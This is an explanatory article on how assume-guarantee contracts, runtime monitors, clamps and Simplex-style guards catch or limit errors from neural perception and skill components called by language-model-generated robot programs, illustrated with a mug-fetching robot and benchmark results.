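# Contracts, Runtime Monitors and Safety Guards on Neural Components in Generated Programs

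## What is a generated program that calls neural components, and where does it fail?

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers have traditionally written it by hand, but since about 2022 researchers have also had language models write it, an approach they call code as policy. In robotics, a policy is any rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. The generated program is ordinary code, usually Python, which a person can read, test and edit. The code leaves much of the difficult work to functions it calls, many of which are trained neural networks that find objects in a camera image, estimate distances or move the arm to grasp something. Even if the program's logic is flawless, the robot can run into a person if one of these networks returns a wrong number. Contracts, runtime monitors and guards are checks that engineers put around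 the networks to catch such errors or limit the harm they do.

A generated program is control code written by a language model that determines which perception functions and skills a robot calls, and when. A neural component is a trained network that the program calls as a function. A skill is a callable behaviour, such as grasping or driving to a point, and is often itself a learned policy.

### Code as policy

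The approach takes its name from *Code as Policies* (2022), by Google's robotics group. The group gave a language model a few example commands, written as comments, each followed by code to carry it out. Given a new command, the model recombined the same function calls into a new program. That program processed the output of perception systems such as object detectors and set the parameters of control functions. If the model's code called an undefined function, the method prompted the model again to define it, and did the same for any undefined functions in the new definition.

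The available functions have since become more numerous and more capable. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing such programs. One of its functions takes an image and a phrase such as "red mug" and returns masks, the sets of pixels that may belong to the mug, each with a confidence score. Another returns a single pixel that points at the object. A grasp planner, also a neural network, proposes positions for the gripper, and conventional code then calculates the joint angles that bring the arm there. Programs can also use a vision-language-action model, a network that maps images and an instruction directly to motor commands, for a whole movement. *CaP-X* proposes this for tasks such as insertion and pouring, where code that plans a motion in advance is brittle. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose programs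 call such models as one tool among several.

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation from images and other inputs, names physical grounding as the central bottleneck for code that controls robots. Code is discrete and symbolic, while a robot moves through a continuous world in which contact, calibration and chance affect the result.

### A program for a mobile robot

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a mug from a shelf in a building where people walk about. A language model might write this:

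```python
1   STOP_DISTANCE = 1.5                    # metres
2   while not at("shelf"):
3       d = nearest_person(camera())       # neural estimate, in metres
4       if d < STOP_DISTANCE:
5           stop()
6       else:
7           drive_towards("shelf", seconds=0.1)
8   ok = grasp("mug")                      # learned skill
9   if ok:
10      say("I have the mug")
11  else:
12      say("The grasp failed")
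```

Line 1 sets the distance at which the robot must stop. Line 2 repeats lines 3 to 7 until the robot reaches the shelf. Line 3 takes a camera image, passes it to a network that estimates how far away the nearest person is, and stores the estimate as `d`. Line 4 compares `d` with the stopping distance. If the person is too close, line 5 halts the wheels; otherwise line 7 drives on for a tenth of a second. At the shelf, line 8 runs a second network, the grasp, which moves the arm and returns true or false. Lines 9 to 12 announce the outcome.

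The program can go wrong in four ways.

The program's logic can be wrong. If the model had put line 3 above the loop, the robot would measure the distance once and drive the whole way using an outdated measurement. The program as printed has a less obvious logic error: it doesn't check for people while the arm moves in line 8. Perfect neural networks would not fix either error. Fu and colleagues give a real example in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, had to write a program to stack a red cube on a green one. The program looked up the positions of both cubes, then moved the empty gripper above the green cube and opened it, without first picking up the red cube.

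Perception in these programs can be wrong, yet it is "trusted, not verified", in the words of Gao and colleagues. If line 3 returns four metres when the person is one metre away, line 4 applies the correct comparison to the wrong distance and the robot drives on. In the tests of Fu and colleagues, a request for the "alphabet soup can" often produced a mask of the tomato sauce can in the same scene. Several of the generated programs they print take the highest-scoring mask without requiring a minimum score, so they accept even a poor match.

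A skill can fail, or return success when it has failed. In one trial the grasp planner proposed a position about 10 centimetres from the base of the robot, while the cube was some 70 centimetres away. Given the logged coordinates afterwards, the language model added a test that rejects any grasp within 20 centimetres of the base, which covers only the failure that had just occurred. False success is harder to detect. One of the generated programs for rearranging a tower of cubes contains a pick routine that closes the gripper, raises the arm and returns true without using the gripper or camera to check whether the robot is holding the cube. If `grasp` in line 8 works like that, the robot will say it has a mug even when it is holding nothing.

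Finally, the check itself can be wrong. The distance estimate may be accurate, but the threshold may be too short for the robot to brake in time. Or the network may return centimetres where line 4 expects metres, so a person one metre away is read as 100 metres away and the robot never stops. Another program in *CaP-X* tests whether a cube has left the table by averaging the height of the pixels in its mask and comparing it with 15 centimetres. This assumes that the table is at height zero and that the mask covers the right cube. Errors in the segmentation can therefore make the test wrong, even though the test should help catch them.

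All four failures can look the same, with a robot standing too close to somebody, but they need different remedies, and the field has a name for each of the main ones. A contract states what a component assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. For example, if the corridor is lit and nothing hides the person, `nearest_person` is right to within 30 centimetres. A guard is a check that must pass before an action proceeds, such as the check in line 4, which must pass before line 7 can drive the robot. A runtime monitor is a process that watches the run and reports when a stated condition is broken, for example when the gripper's force sensor reads zero after line 8 has returned true. A shield is a guard that maps each state, or each set of possible states, to the actions allowed there. For example, the robot may only stop when it is within 1.5 metres of a person, may drive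 only slowly from there up to three metres, and may drive at any speed beyond that. A fallback is the simple behaviour that takes over when a guard's check fails or a monitor reports a violation, here the `stop()` in line 5.

### How often such programs fail

*CaP-X* contains the most systematic measurements. Its benchmark, CaP-Bench, has seven core tasks in simulation: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, re-stacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. Each task ran for 100 trials per tier, where a tier is one combination of available functions and feedback. The paper counts 12 models but lists 13: seven closed (Gemini-3-Pro, o1, o4-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and six open (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3 235B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1).

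Two of the tiers separate errors of perception from errors of planning. In S1 the program receives true object positions straight from the simulator. In S2 it calls the same high-level functions, but these now work from colour and depth images through real perception networks. Tiers S3 and S4 replace the high-level functions with their low-level parts, with and without usage examples. Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, so real perception had a cost even where the functions stayed the same. It also took time: with Gemini-3-Pro, an average cube-stacking trial lasted 12.9 seconds in S1 and 20.0 in S2. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by trial and error, they did so in S1, because in S2 a correct program can fail through no fault of its own and the training signal then punishes good code. They tested the trained model under real perception:

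| Success in S2, 100 trials per task | Cube lift | Cube stack | Spill wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 25% | 4% | 30% |
| Same model after training | 80% | 44% | 93% |
| Script by a human expert | 93% | 73% | 100% |

Every row uses the same perception networks, so the differences between rows come mainly from the code. The failures that remain with the human-written scripts are a rough measure of how often something other than the code goes wrong. Those scripts failed on 27 in 100 stacks, and faulty logic is an unlikely cause because their programmers had debugged them at length. Misjudged positions and slipping grasps are more likely causes, though the figures don't show how many failures came from each.

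Those scripts averaged 88.5% on the single-turn tiers, where a program runs once and cannot be revised. Seven of the paper's authors wrote them, each with at least two years of robot programming experience and the same functions that the models had. The scripts for lifting and stacking took them less than a day, while those for peg insertion and the handover took two to three weeks each. The comparison with a model's first attempt is therefore uneven. Fu and colleagues treat 88.5% as close to the best that fixed code can do with these functions, though roughly one trial in nine still failed.

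Letting the model see the result and write more code recovers part of the loss. In the tiers that allow this, the model first received only printed output and error messages, which helped most models. Adding the raw camera image lowered performance, perhaps because models seldom learn to write code and interpret images of physical work together. A visual differencing module helped most. This module is a second model, here Gemini-3-Pro, that describes the scene in text on the first turn. On later turns it lists what has changed since the previous image and judges whether the task is complete. Fu and colleagues combined the module with a library of reusable functions and several parallel drafts of each program into an agent named CaP-Agent0. The agent stacked cubes in 98 of 100 trials, well above the human script's rate, which suggests that many failed stacks are visible in the images and can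 be retried. Its average over the seven tasks was 68.29%, with 20% on the handover and 0% on peg insertion.

However, the module is itself a neural component, so its check for completion can also be wrong. Fu and colleagues noticed inaccurate verification among the failures. They tried a stricter prompt that told the model to assume nothing and demand concrete evidence for each step, but the average did not improve, at 65.43%.

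These models date from 2025 or earlier, and results have changed since. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) moved revision from the moment of use to a training phase, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a whole repository of control code and tests it in the simulator. The finished code succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70.0%) in a single turn. CaP-Agent0 needs up to 66 model calls per trial to reach 68.29%, and drops to 24% when limited to one turn without its supporting machinery. On cube lifting and stacking alone, *CaPtain* (2026) reports a score of 75.0 for a four-billion-parameter model trained to write robot code, against 73.5 for Gemini-3-Pro, 55.5 for GPT-5.2 and 54.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. With more time per trial, the small model completed 39 of 40. General models are also improving fast. In the same paper, an agent driven by GPT-5.5 scored 1.1 on RoboDojo, a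 harder manipulation benchmark, and one driven by GPT-6 Astra scored 29.0.

The best figures on physical robots come from *ACE-CaP-0* (2026). A coding agent developed one program for each of eight tasks and could request human demonstrations and simulation as it worked. The programs then ran unchanged, without a person or a language model involved, and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%). Each program was tested on the task and equipment it was developed for, so this result is little evidence of how the programs would perform in a new room. A side experiment on plugging in a charger suggests that code fitted to one set of sensor readings can fail on another. One program, refined entirely in simulation, failed to pick up the plug in all 30 trials on the real robot. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real sensor's blind zone at close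 range. The team calls the failure consistent with these differences, but there was only one development run of this kind.

All of these numbers measure task completion, so a dropped cube counts as a failed trial. The benchmarks don't report how often the network misses a person, which is the failure that matters most in line 3 of the running example.

### How errors compound

A program can fail often even when each neural call usually succeeds. If a program makes *n* calls, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the program succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per call, a program with ten calls succeeds about 60% of the time, and one with twenty calls succeeds about 36% of the time. For a ten-call program to succeed 95% of the time, each call must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

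Real calls are rarely independent. A dark room degrades every perception call at once, so failures cluster in the same runs, and more runs have no failures than if the calls were independent. If each of ten calls succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed can be anywhere from 50%, when no two calls fail in the same run, to 95%, when all ten always fail together.

In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the CaP-X agent completed 5% of a set of multi-stage household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator. Ten independent steps that each succeed 74% of the time would give the same rate, but so would a few steps that nearly always fail. Gao and colleagues add that without checks of the world's state between steps, an error in the middle of the chain is discovered only at the end.

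Checking each step makes the program more likely to succeed, but most of the benefit depends on how many failures the check catches. Suppose that every failure is harmless, that the check detects all of them, and that the program can retry a failed step once with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all ten steps succeed 97.5% of the time. If the check misses half of the failures, all ten steps succeed only about 77% of the time.

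The driving loop in lines 2 to 7 is different because the robot looks at the same person repeatedly. One bad reading does little damage if the next, a tenth of a second later, is right. But consecutive images are nearly identical, and whatever hid the person in the first, such as a dark coat or glare from the window, is probably still there in the tenth. If the network misses a person in 5% of images, the chance of missing them for a full second may therefore be not far below 5%, whereas it would be about one in ten trillion if errors were independent.

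## What does a contract on a neural component say?

Programmers attach preconditions and postconditions to ordinary functions. A precondition must be true when the program calls the function, and a postcondition will then be true when the function returns. A square-root function, for example, requires a number that is not negative and returns a number whose square equals the input, up to rounding. A contract on `nearest_person` has the same two halves, but both are harder to check. The program can test in one line whether a number is negative. But it has only the camera image to work from here, so it can't test whether somebody is standing out of sight behind a pillar or compare the network's estimate with the true distance. The robot also keeps moving after the function returns, so the conditions have to cover a whole run. Engineers who build physical systems use a more general form for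 this, the assume-guarantee contract.

### The definition

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition using only sets. A behaviour is a complete record of one possible run, giving the value of every variable at every moment, including the lighting, the true distance to the person and the number the network returns. A component is the set *M* of behaviours possible when it is part of the system. Connecting two components means intersecting their sets, because a run of the whole system must be possible for each component.

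A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumption and *G* is the set that satisfy the guarantee. An environment *E* is legal if all its behaviours lie in *A* (*E* ⊆ *A*). A component *M* implements the contract if it produces only behaviours in *G* when it runs in a legal environment (*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*).

In the contract already given for `nearest_person`, *A* is the set of runs in which the corridor is lit and nothing hides the person, and *G* is the set of runs in which every estimate is within 0.3 metres of the truth. A network that is accurate to within 0.2 metres in good light but returns nonsense in the dark implements this contract, because the dark runs lie outside *A*. Adding all the runs outside *A*, written ¬*A*, to the guarantee therefore doesn't change which networks implement the contract. Theorists call the contract with the enlarged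 guarantee, *G* ∪ ¬*A*, saturated. This form shortens the formulas and makes it clear that the contract permits any behaviour, including collisions, in runs where the assumption fails.

A contract can also be useless from the start. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) calls a contract inconsistent if no component can implement it and incompatible if it has no legal environment. Incompatibility is easier to overlook because if no real corridor can meet the assumption, every network implements the contract, including one that always returns four metres.

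### Refinement, composition and quotient

One component can replace another if its contract refines the other's. A saturated contract (*A*′, *G*′) refines (*A*, *G*) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less: *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*. For example, the contract of a detector that is right to within 0.2 metres in any light refines that of a detector that is right to within 0.3 metres in a lit corridor. The contract of a new network that is right to within 0.1 metres only when the lights are at full brightness doesn't refine the 0.3-metre contract, even if the network scores better on every benchmark. If the network replaced that detector, a proof that relied on the old contract would no longer cover a dimly lit corridor.

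Composition gives the contract of a system built from parts. For saturated contracts it is

(*A*₁, *G*₁) ⊗ (*A*₂, *G*₂) = ((*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂), *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂).

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that the system is sure to satisfy when each part satisfies its own contract. The last term of the assumption lets one part's guarantee satisfy the other part's assumption, so the environment doesn't have to exclude behaviours that the parts together already rule out.

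Incer and colleagues describe two buffers in a row. The first takes an input *i*, assumes *i* ≤ 2 and guarantees an output *o* ≤ *i*. The second takes *o*, assumes *o* ≤ 1 and guarantees *o*′ ≤ *o*. An input of 2 meets the first buffer's assumption, but the first buffer could then output 2, which violates the second's assumption. The pair therefore has to assume *i* ≤ 1, and it guarantees *o*′ ≤ *i*. Their software, Pacti, computes such contracts automatically and removes internal variables such as *o*, so the result contains only the system's inputs and outputs.

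The quotient solves the reverse problem. Given the contracts for the whole system and for one existing part, it specifies what the missing part must do. The missing part may assume whatever the whole system assumes, and also that the existing part keeps its contract. It must deliver the system's guarantee and ensure that the existing part's assumption holds. For example, suppose the system assumes *i* ≤ 1 and must guarantee *o*′ ≤ 2*i* + 1, and the existing part guarantees *o* ≤ 2*i* for any *i* up to 2. The missing part may then assume *o* ≤ 2 and must guarantee *o*′ ≤ *o* + 1. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume Guarantee Contracts*, report a closed formula for the quotient. A contract for the missing part solves the problem exactly when it refines the quotient.

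### The stopping distance as a contract

Suppose the robot from the running example drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². It takes an image every 0.1 seconds, and 0.2 seconds pass between an image and the moment the brakes engage. How much room does it need to stop before reaching a person who is standing still?

Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), here 0.25 metres. The robot covers another 0.2 metres before the brakes engage. The person may also come within range just after an image is taken, in which case the robot travels a further 0.1 metres before the next one. The total is 0.55 metres.

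With a perfect detector, the stopping distance in line 1 of the program would have to be at least 0.55 metres. If the detector can overstate the distance by *e*, a person 0.55 metres away may appear to be 0.55 + *e* away, so the threshold has to grow by *e*:

threshold ≥ *v*²/2*a* + *v* × (latency + time between checks) + *e*

An error of 0.3 metres requires a threshold of 0.85 metres, so a threshold of 1.0 metre is safe. An error of 0.5 metres requires 1.05 metres, so 1.0 metre is unsafe. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres and the person is 0.50 metres away. The detector returns 1.00, which is not below the threshold, and the robot drives on. A tenth of a second later the person is 0.40 metres away and the detector returns 0.90, which triggers a stop. But the robot needs 0.45 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.45 m/s. Underestimates only make the robot stop too early, so the guarantee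 needs to limit only how far the estimate exceeds the true distance. Researchers use the term "perception contract" for a limit on a perception module's error that is tight enough to keep the whole control loop safe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also uses this notion.

The argument combines three contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Corridor lit, person in view | Estimate at most 0.5 m above the true distance |
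| Program, lines 3 to 7 | A new image every 0.1 s | Stop command whenever the estimate is below 1.05 m |
| Wheels and brakes | Dry floor, speed at most 1 m/s | Robot at rest within 0.45 m of where it took the image |

Together they guarantee that the robot comes to rest before it reaches the person, but with no margin. The guarantee also holds only if the person stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 1.12 metres in the 0.8 seconds it may take to stop. The robot would then need 1.67 metres even with a perfect detector, more than the 1.5 metres in the program as printed.

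Suppose the detector misses the person and returns four metres, the distance to somebody further down the corridor. The network has still satisfied its contract if the person was behind a pillar, because the detector's assumption was then false, but it has violated the contract if the person was in full view. In both cases the estimate is far more than 0.5 metres too high, so the stopping argument's assumption is false and the combined contract guarantees nothing about where the robot will stop.

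A contract does not prevent such a miss. In their research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that such specifications document what a learned component needs and what its outputs should satisfy, but are not formal guarantees in themselves. They also recommend that a component return "unknown" when its assumptions fail, when observations are missing or when its uncertainty is too high. Line 4 could then stop the robot on "unknown" as well as on a short distance. This helps when the failure is detectable, as with a black image. But given a clear picture of a corridor with somebody behind the pillar, the network may still return a distance with high confidence.

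### From a required outcome to a required accuracy

In the stopping example, we derived the threshold from the detector's error. Engineers often want to work backwards, from a required level of safety to the accuracy the detector must reach. Incer and colleagues do this for a car approaching a crosswalk. The crosswalk may contain a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and the car should stop only for the pedestrian.

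The calculation builds on *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021), which starts with the network's confusion matrix, a table of how often it assigns each label to each true class. In the paper's illustrative matrix, the network labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as another object twice, and as nothing three times. At every step the car prepares to stop if the current label is a pedestrian, slows down if it is an object and speeds up if it is an empty crosswalk. For each position and speed, the method finds where the controller would take the car next under each possible label, and gives that move the label's probability from the matrix. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, with fixed probabilities. A standard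 program then calculates how likely the car is to meet its requirement. A car that never exceeds the lowest speed can stop in one step, so only the last label matters. If the crosswalk holds an object, which the network mislabels as a pedestrian 2 times in 15, this car correctly drives on with a probability of 13/15, or about 87%.

Tuning the network to miss fewer pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for them, but also more likely to stop for objects and at empty crosswalks. No single setting was best for every requirement.

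Pacti turns these results into contracts. For the pedestrian controller, Incer and colleagues fixed the true-positive rate (the share of pedestrians that the network labels correctly), varied the remaining errors and drew a straight line below the resulting probabilities. The contract assumes a true-positive rate TP of at least 0.6 and guarantees that the car behaves correctly with a probability of at least 1.58 × TP − 0.622. The controllers for objects and empty crosswalks have similar contracts. Pacti merges the three into one contract that combines all their assumptions and all their guarantees.

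The contract for the whole car requires it to behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1*d*) at a distance *d* between 1 and 10 units. Dividing this contract by the merged controller contract gives the detector's contract, which requires TP to be at least 1.02 − 0.063*d* and never below 0.6.

| Distance to crosswalk | Required of the car | Required true-positive rate |
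|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 49.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 | 29.7% | 60% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

A team that trains detectors can test any candidate against these rates without simulating the car. The figures only illustrate the method, since requiring a car to behave correctly half the time is too weak a standard for real use. The method draws a new label at random at each step, as if successive images were independent, so it is too optimistic when the car relies on having several chances to detect the pedestrian.

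### Contracts with probabilities

In the crosswalk example, one component passes probabilities to the next as ordinary numbers. There are two other common ways to include probabilities in a contract, and they mean different things.

*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) puts the probability inside the assumption or the guarantee. For example, a guarantee might be that, at each check, the estimate has at least a 99% probability of being at most 0.5 metres too high. A component still either meets this guarantee or doesn't, so refinement and composition work as before. However, the paper's logic attaches the probability to a value at one moment, not to a whole run. Ten seconds of driving contain 100 checks, and because errors can cluster, a 99% probability at each check doesn't determine the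 probability that all 100 estimates are within the limit.

The alternative is to give the probability that a run satisfies the contract. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) attaches two numbers to each contract: a lower bound *p* on that probability, and a confidence *c* that the bound is right, since it may come from a limited number of tests. If two parts satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, the combined system satisfies the composed contract with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, even if the failures aren't independent. The confidences multiply if the evidence for each part was gathered independently.

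Their main case study is an automatic emergency brake with a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which represents a learned component, has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three measured distances. A computer-checked proof confirms that the median is accurate if any two of the distances are, whatever the third is. The system brakes fully when the measured distance is below a safety buffer plus the sensor error, a rule with the same form as the stopping-distance formula.

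Both manufacturers' conditions held in 35% of the simulated situations, which therefore needed no testing of the perception system. Vin and colleagues spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could show with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. The gain comes from trusting the manufacturers, and the 94.59% figure also assumes that the brakes are 99% reliable. The simulated camera returned the true distance with a little random noise, so the study provides little evidence of how a real vision network would perform.

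A run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If the lights are off in 30% of runs, a detector that assumes good light satisfies its contract in all of those runs, however badly it performs. A 95% probability of satisfying the contract is therefore informative only together with the share of runs in which the assumption held.

### Why a skill's postcondition is statistical

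A simple contract for `grasp` requires the mug to be visible and within reach beforehand, and the gripper to be holding it afterwards. *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots, gives each skill in its library such preconditions about what the camera sees and what the arm can reach. It lists "intended effects" rather than guaranteed ones, and a judge checks the outcome against new images after each attempt.

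The caution is justified because no one can yet tell from a network's weights whether a grasp will succeed, so engineers run trials and count the successes. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested learned household skills in simulation, starting each from a clean position taken from a human demonstration. Picking up an object succeeded in 28 of 29 trials, which supports a true success rate of at least about 85% with 95% confidence. Placing an object on a surface succeeded in all six trials, which supports a rate of at least only about 61% at the same confidence.

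These rates also apply only to the starting positions in the test. When an agent chained the same skills in ten household tasks, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps. Compounding failures alone don't explain a figure that low. In isolated trials, the skills succeeded 90 times out of 104, and at that rate a chain of twelve skills, roughly the average plan, would complete about 44% of its steps before the first failure, even without retries. Rui and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the state in which each skill leaves the robot and its surroundings, such as a shifted gripper or an object that has moved or is at an odd angle to the camera. The size of the gap is uncertain because each task had only three runs and the isolated and chained trials were scored differently.

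In contract-algebra terms, one skill's guarantee didn't satisfy the next skill's assumption. A navigation skill may end with the can in view but out of the arm's reach. When Rui and colleagues required the can to be at arm's length before the robot moved on, the check exposed 12 more such failures and the robot completed the planned steps of one more task, though poor control of the arm remained the most common problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) accounts for this dependence in planning by scoring a sequence of skills by the joint probability that all of them succeed from the present state, so a success rate of 28 in 29 from clean starts can't simply be multiplied in.

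### Guarantees about a model and about the world

The stopping calculation assumes that the robot brakes at exactly 2 m/s², but it doesn't prove that the actual robot in the corridor does. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the braking distance doubles to half a metre, and the threshold of 1.05 metres is too short.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make this distinction precise. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model and of the material that engineers used to build it, such as training data or calibration logs. An operational guarantee is a property of a real system in its real surroundings, and somebody could show it to be false by watching the system. Assumptions connect the two:

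(the model satisfies the abstract guarantee) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the operational guarantee)

They then examined 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, and those that did mostly described properties from training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Of the labels they gave to assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception together. They assigned these labels by hand and warn that their broad category for models may have absorbed some assumptions that belong under perception. Even so, many published safety proofs seem to leave out assumptions about perception, which are the most likely to fail in a robot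 that relies on a camera.

For random errors, they recommend guaranteeing, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ over the data collected, that the system behaves correctly in use with a probability of at least 1 − α. The pick-up skill fits this form, with δ = 0.05 and α of about 0.15. The guarantee remains abstract until somebody checks that the robot will start its grasps from the same kinds of positions as in the 29 trials.

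### Contracts at the hand-off

Some assumptions are lost when a network's output becomes a fact in the program. Line 3 of the running example stores a bare number, without recording whether the unit is metres or centimetres, how old the image is, or which version of the network produced the number.

In the 2026 doctoral plan *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler proposes a four-part "seam contract" for the hand-off itself. A data format specifies what crosses the boundary, including confidence scores, timestamps and the identity of the model. A set of rules with a version number specifies when the program may use the data, for instance only if the image is less than 0.2 seconds old. A runtime monitor checks each item against these rules and triggers a fallback if a check fails. A log records which rules applied and what the monitor found.

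With such a contract, `nearest_person` would return a distance together with its unit, time and model version, and the robot would stop if the reading was stale. Schuler proposed this but had not yet built the tool or run the planned evaluation, which is to use a simulated perception system and an office assistant based on a language model. Schuler's plan also identifies a harder problem, which is that a new network can return data in exactly the same format but make different mistakes. A monitor can check a timestamp immediately, but only new tests can show whether a stated error of 0.5 metres is still accurate.

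## What can a guard guarantee whatever the network returns?

Engineers have to test the contract on `nearest_person` again whenever the network changes. Some guards avoid this because they don't rely on the network being right. They check the command about to be sent to the motors against fixed limits or a simpler sensor's measurements. Line 4 of the running example does rely on the network, because it reads the network's own estimate.

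### Range checks, clamps and timeouts

The simplest guards reject outputs that cannot be right. A distance must be a number, it can't be negative, and it shouldn't exceed 20 metres if that is as far as the camera can see people. If the network returns centimetres instead of metres, these checks catch the error when the person is one metre away, because 100 is out of range. But they accept 15 when the person is 15 centimetres away, and they accept any other wrong distance within the range, such as four metres.

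Numerical code also sometimes returns NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for results such as infinity minus infinity. In Python the comparison `nan < 1.5` is false, so line 4 would treat NaN as a clear path and the robot would drive on.

A clamp replaces any command outside a fixed interval with the nearest end of that interval. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on guards for vehicles and robots, gives the usual formula for an interval from −1 to 1 as max(−1, min(1, *u*)). A command of 0.4 stays as it is and a command of 7 becomes 1. If a programmer copies the formula directly into Python, NaN also becomes 1, which may mean full speed ahead, so the type check has to come before the clamp.

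A speed clamp limits harm in a way that is easy to calculate. Braking distance and impact energy grow with the square of the speed, so lowering the running example's limit from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s cuts the braking distance from 25 centimetres to about 6. A force clamp likewise limits how hard a gripper can squeeze. But a clamp on each command doesn't limit the sum of the commands. An arm that may move at most two centimetres per step can still reach a face one metre away in 50 steps, so it also needs a limit on its position.

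An action mask is a list of the commands allowed in the current state, from which the controller must choose. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare masking with two ways of correcting a command after the controller has chosen it. Replacement substitutes a command known to be safe, such as braking. Projection substitutes the closest safe command, for example 0.6 m/s when the controller requested 1 m/s. They tested all three on networks that were learning to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a four-rotor drone. All three kept the systems safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Replacement also suits generated programs, because engineers can add it without changing the program's code.

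Timeouts cover the case where a network never returns. If `grasp` in line 8 never finishes, the program waits with the arm stretched out, and a timer in a separate process has to stop the arm. Exceptions need similar treatment. If `nearest_person` returns Python's empty value, `None`, the comparison in line 4 raises an error that ends the program, and the wheels may keep following their last command unless something else stops them.

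*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) uses several of these guards around code that changes after every trial. Claude Code, a coding agent, watches a simulated robot arm fail and then rewrites the arm's whole controller. The system first compiles the new code in isolation. If the code doesn't compile, lacks the required functions or raises an error at startup, the system returns to the previous working controller. During a trial, the system clamps every arm movement command to between −2 and 2 and every gripper command to between −1 and 1. If the controller raises an exception, the system sends a zero command for that step.

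### The Simplex pattern

A fixed clamp applies everywhere, so a speed limit low enough to be safe beside a wall also slows the robot in an empty hall. The Simplex architecture lets the limit depend on the situation. It combines an unverified controller (here the generated program and its networks) with a simple, verified one (here full braking). A switch leaves the unverified controller in charge as long as the simple one could still keep the robot safe.

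To define "could still", Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule now. A car two feet from a wall travelling at 100 miles per hour is in this set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The second, smaller set contains only the states from which the simple controller can keep to the rules from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable. For a robot that brakes at deceleration *a* and is a distance *d* from a fixed obstacle, the recoverable states are those with speed *v* ≤ √(2*ad*).

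The switch repeats the same procedure at every control step:

1. Measure the state, here the robot's speed and its distance from the obstacle.
2. Take the command that the unverified controller proposes.
3. Use a model of the robot to predict the state one step later under that command.
4. If the predicted state is recoverable, pass the command to the motors.
5. Otherwise, send the simple controller's command instead.

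Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s towards a closed door, brakes at 2 m/s² and runs the switch every 0.1 seconds. If the brakes engage without delay, it needs 0.25 metres to stop.

| Distance to door now | Distance after another 0.1 s of driving | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 m | 0.38 m | Drive on |
| 0.38 m | 0.28 m | Drive on |
| 0.28 m | 0.18 m, too short to stop | Brake now |

The robot stops three centimetres from the door. If the switch acted one step later, at 0.18 metres, the robot would hit the door at about 0.53 m/s, even though it had broken no rule until then. Any guard that tests only the constraint set has this defect.

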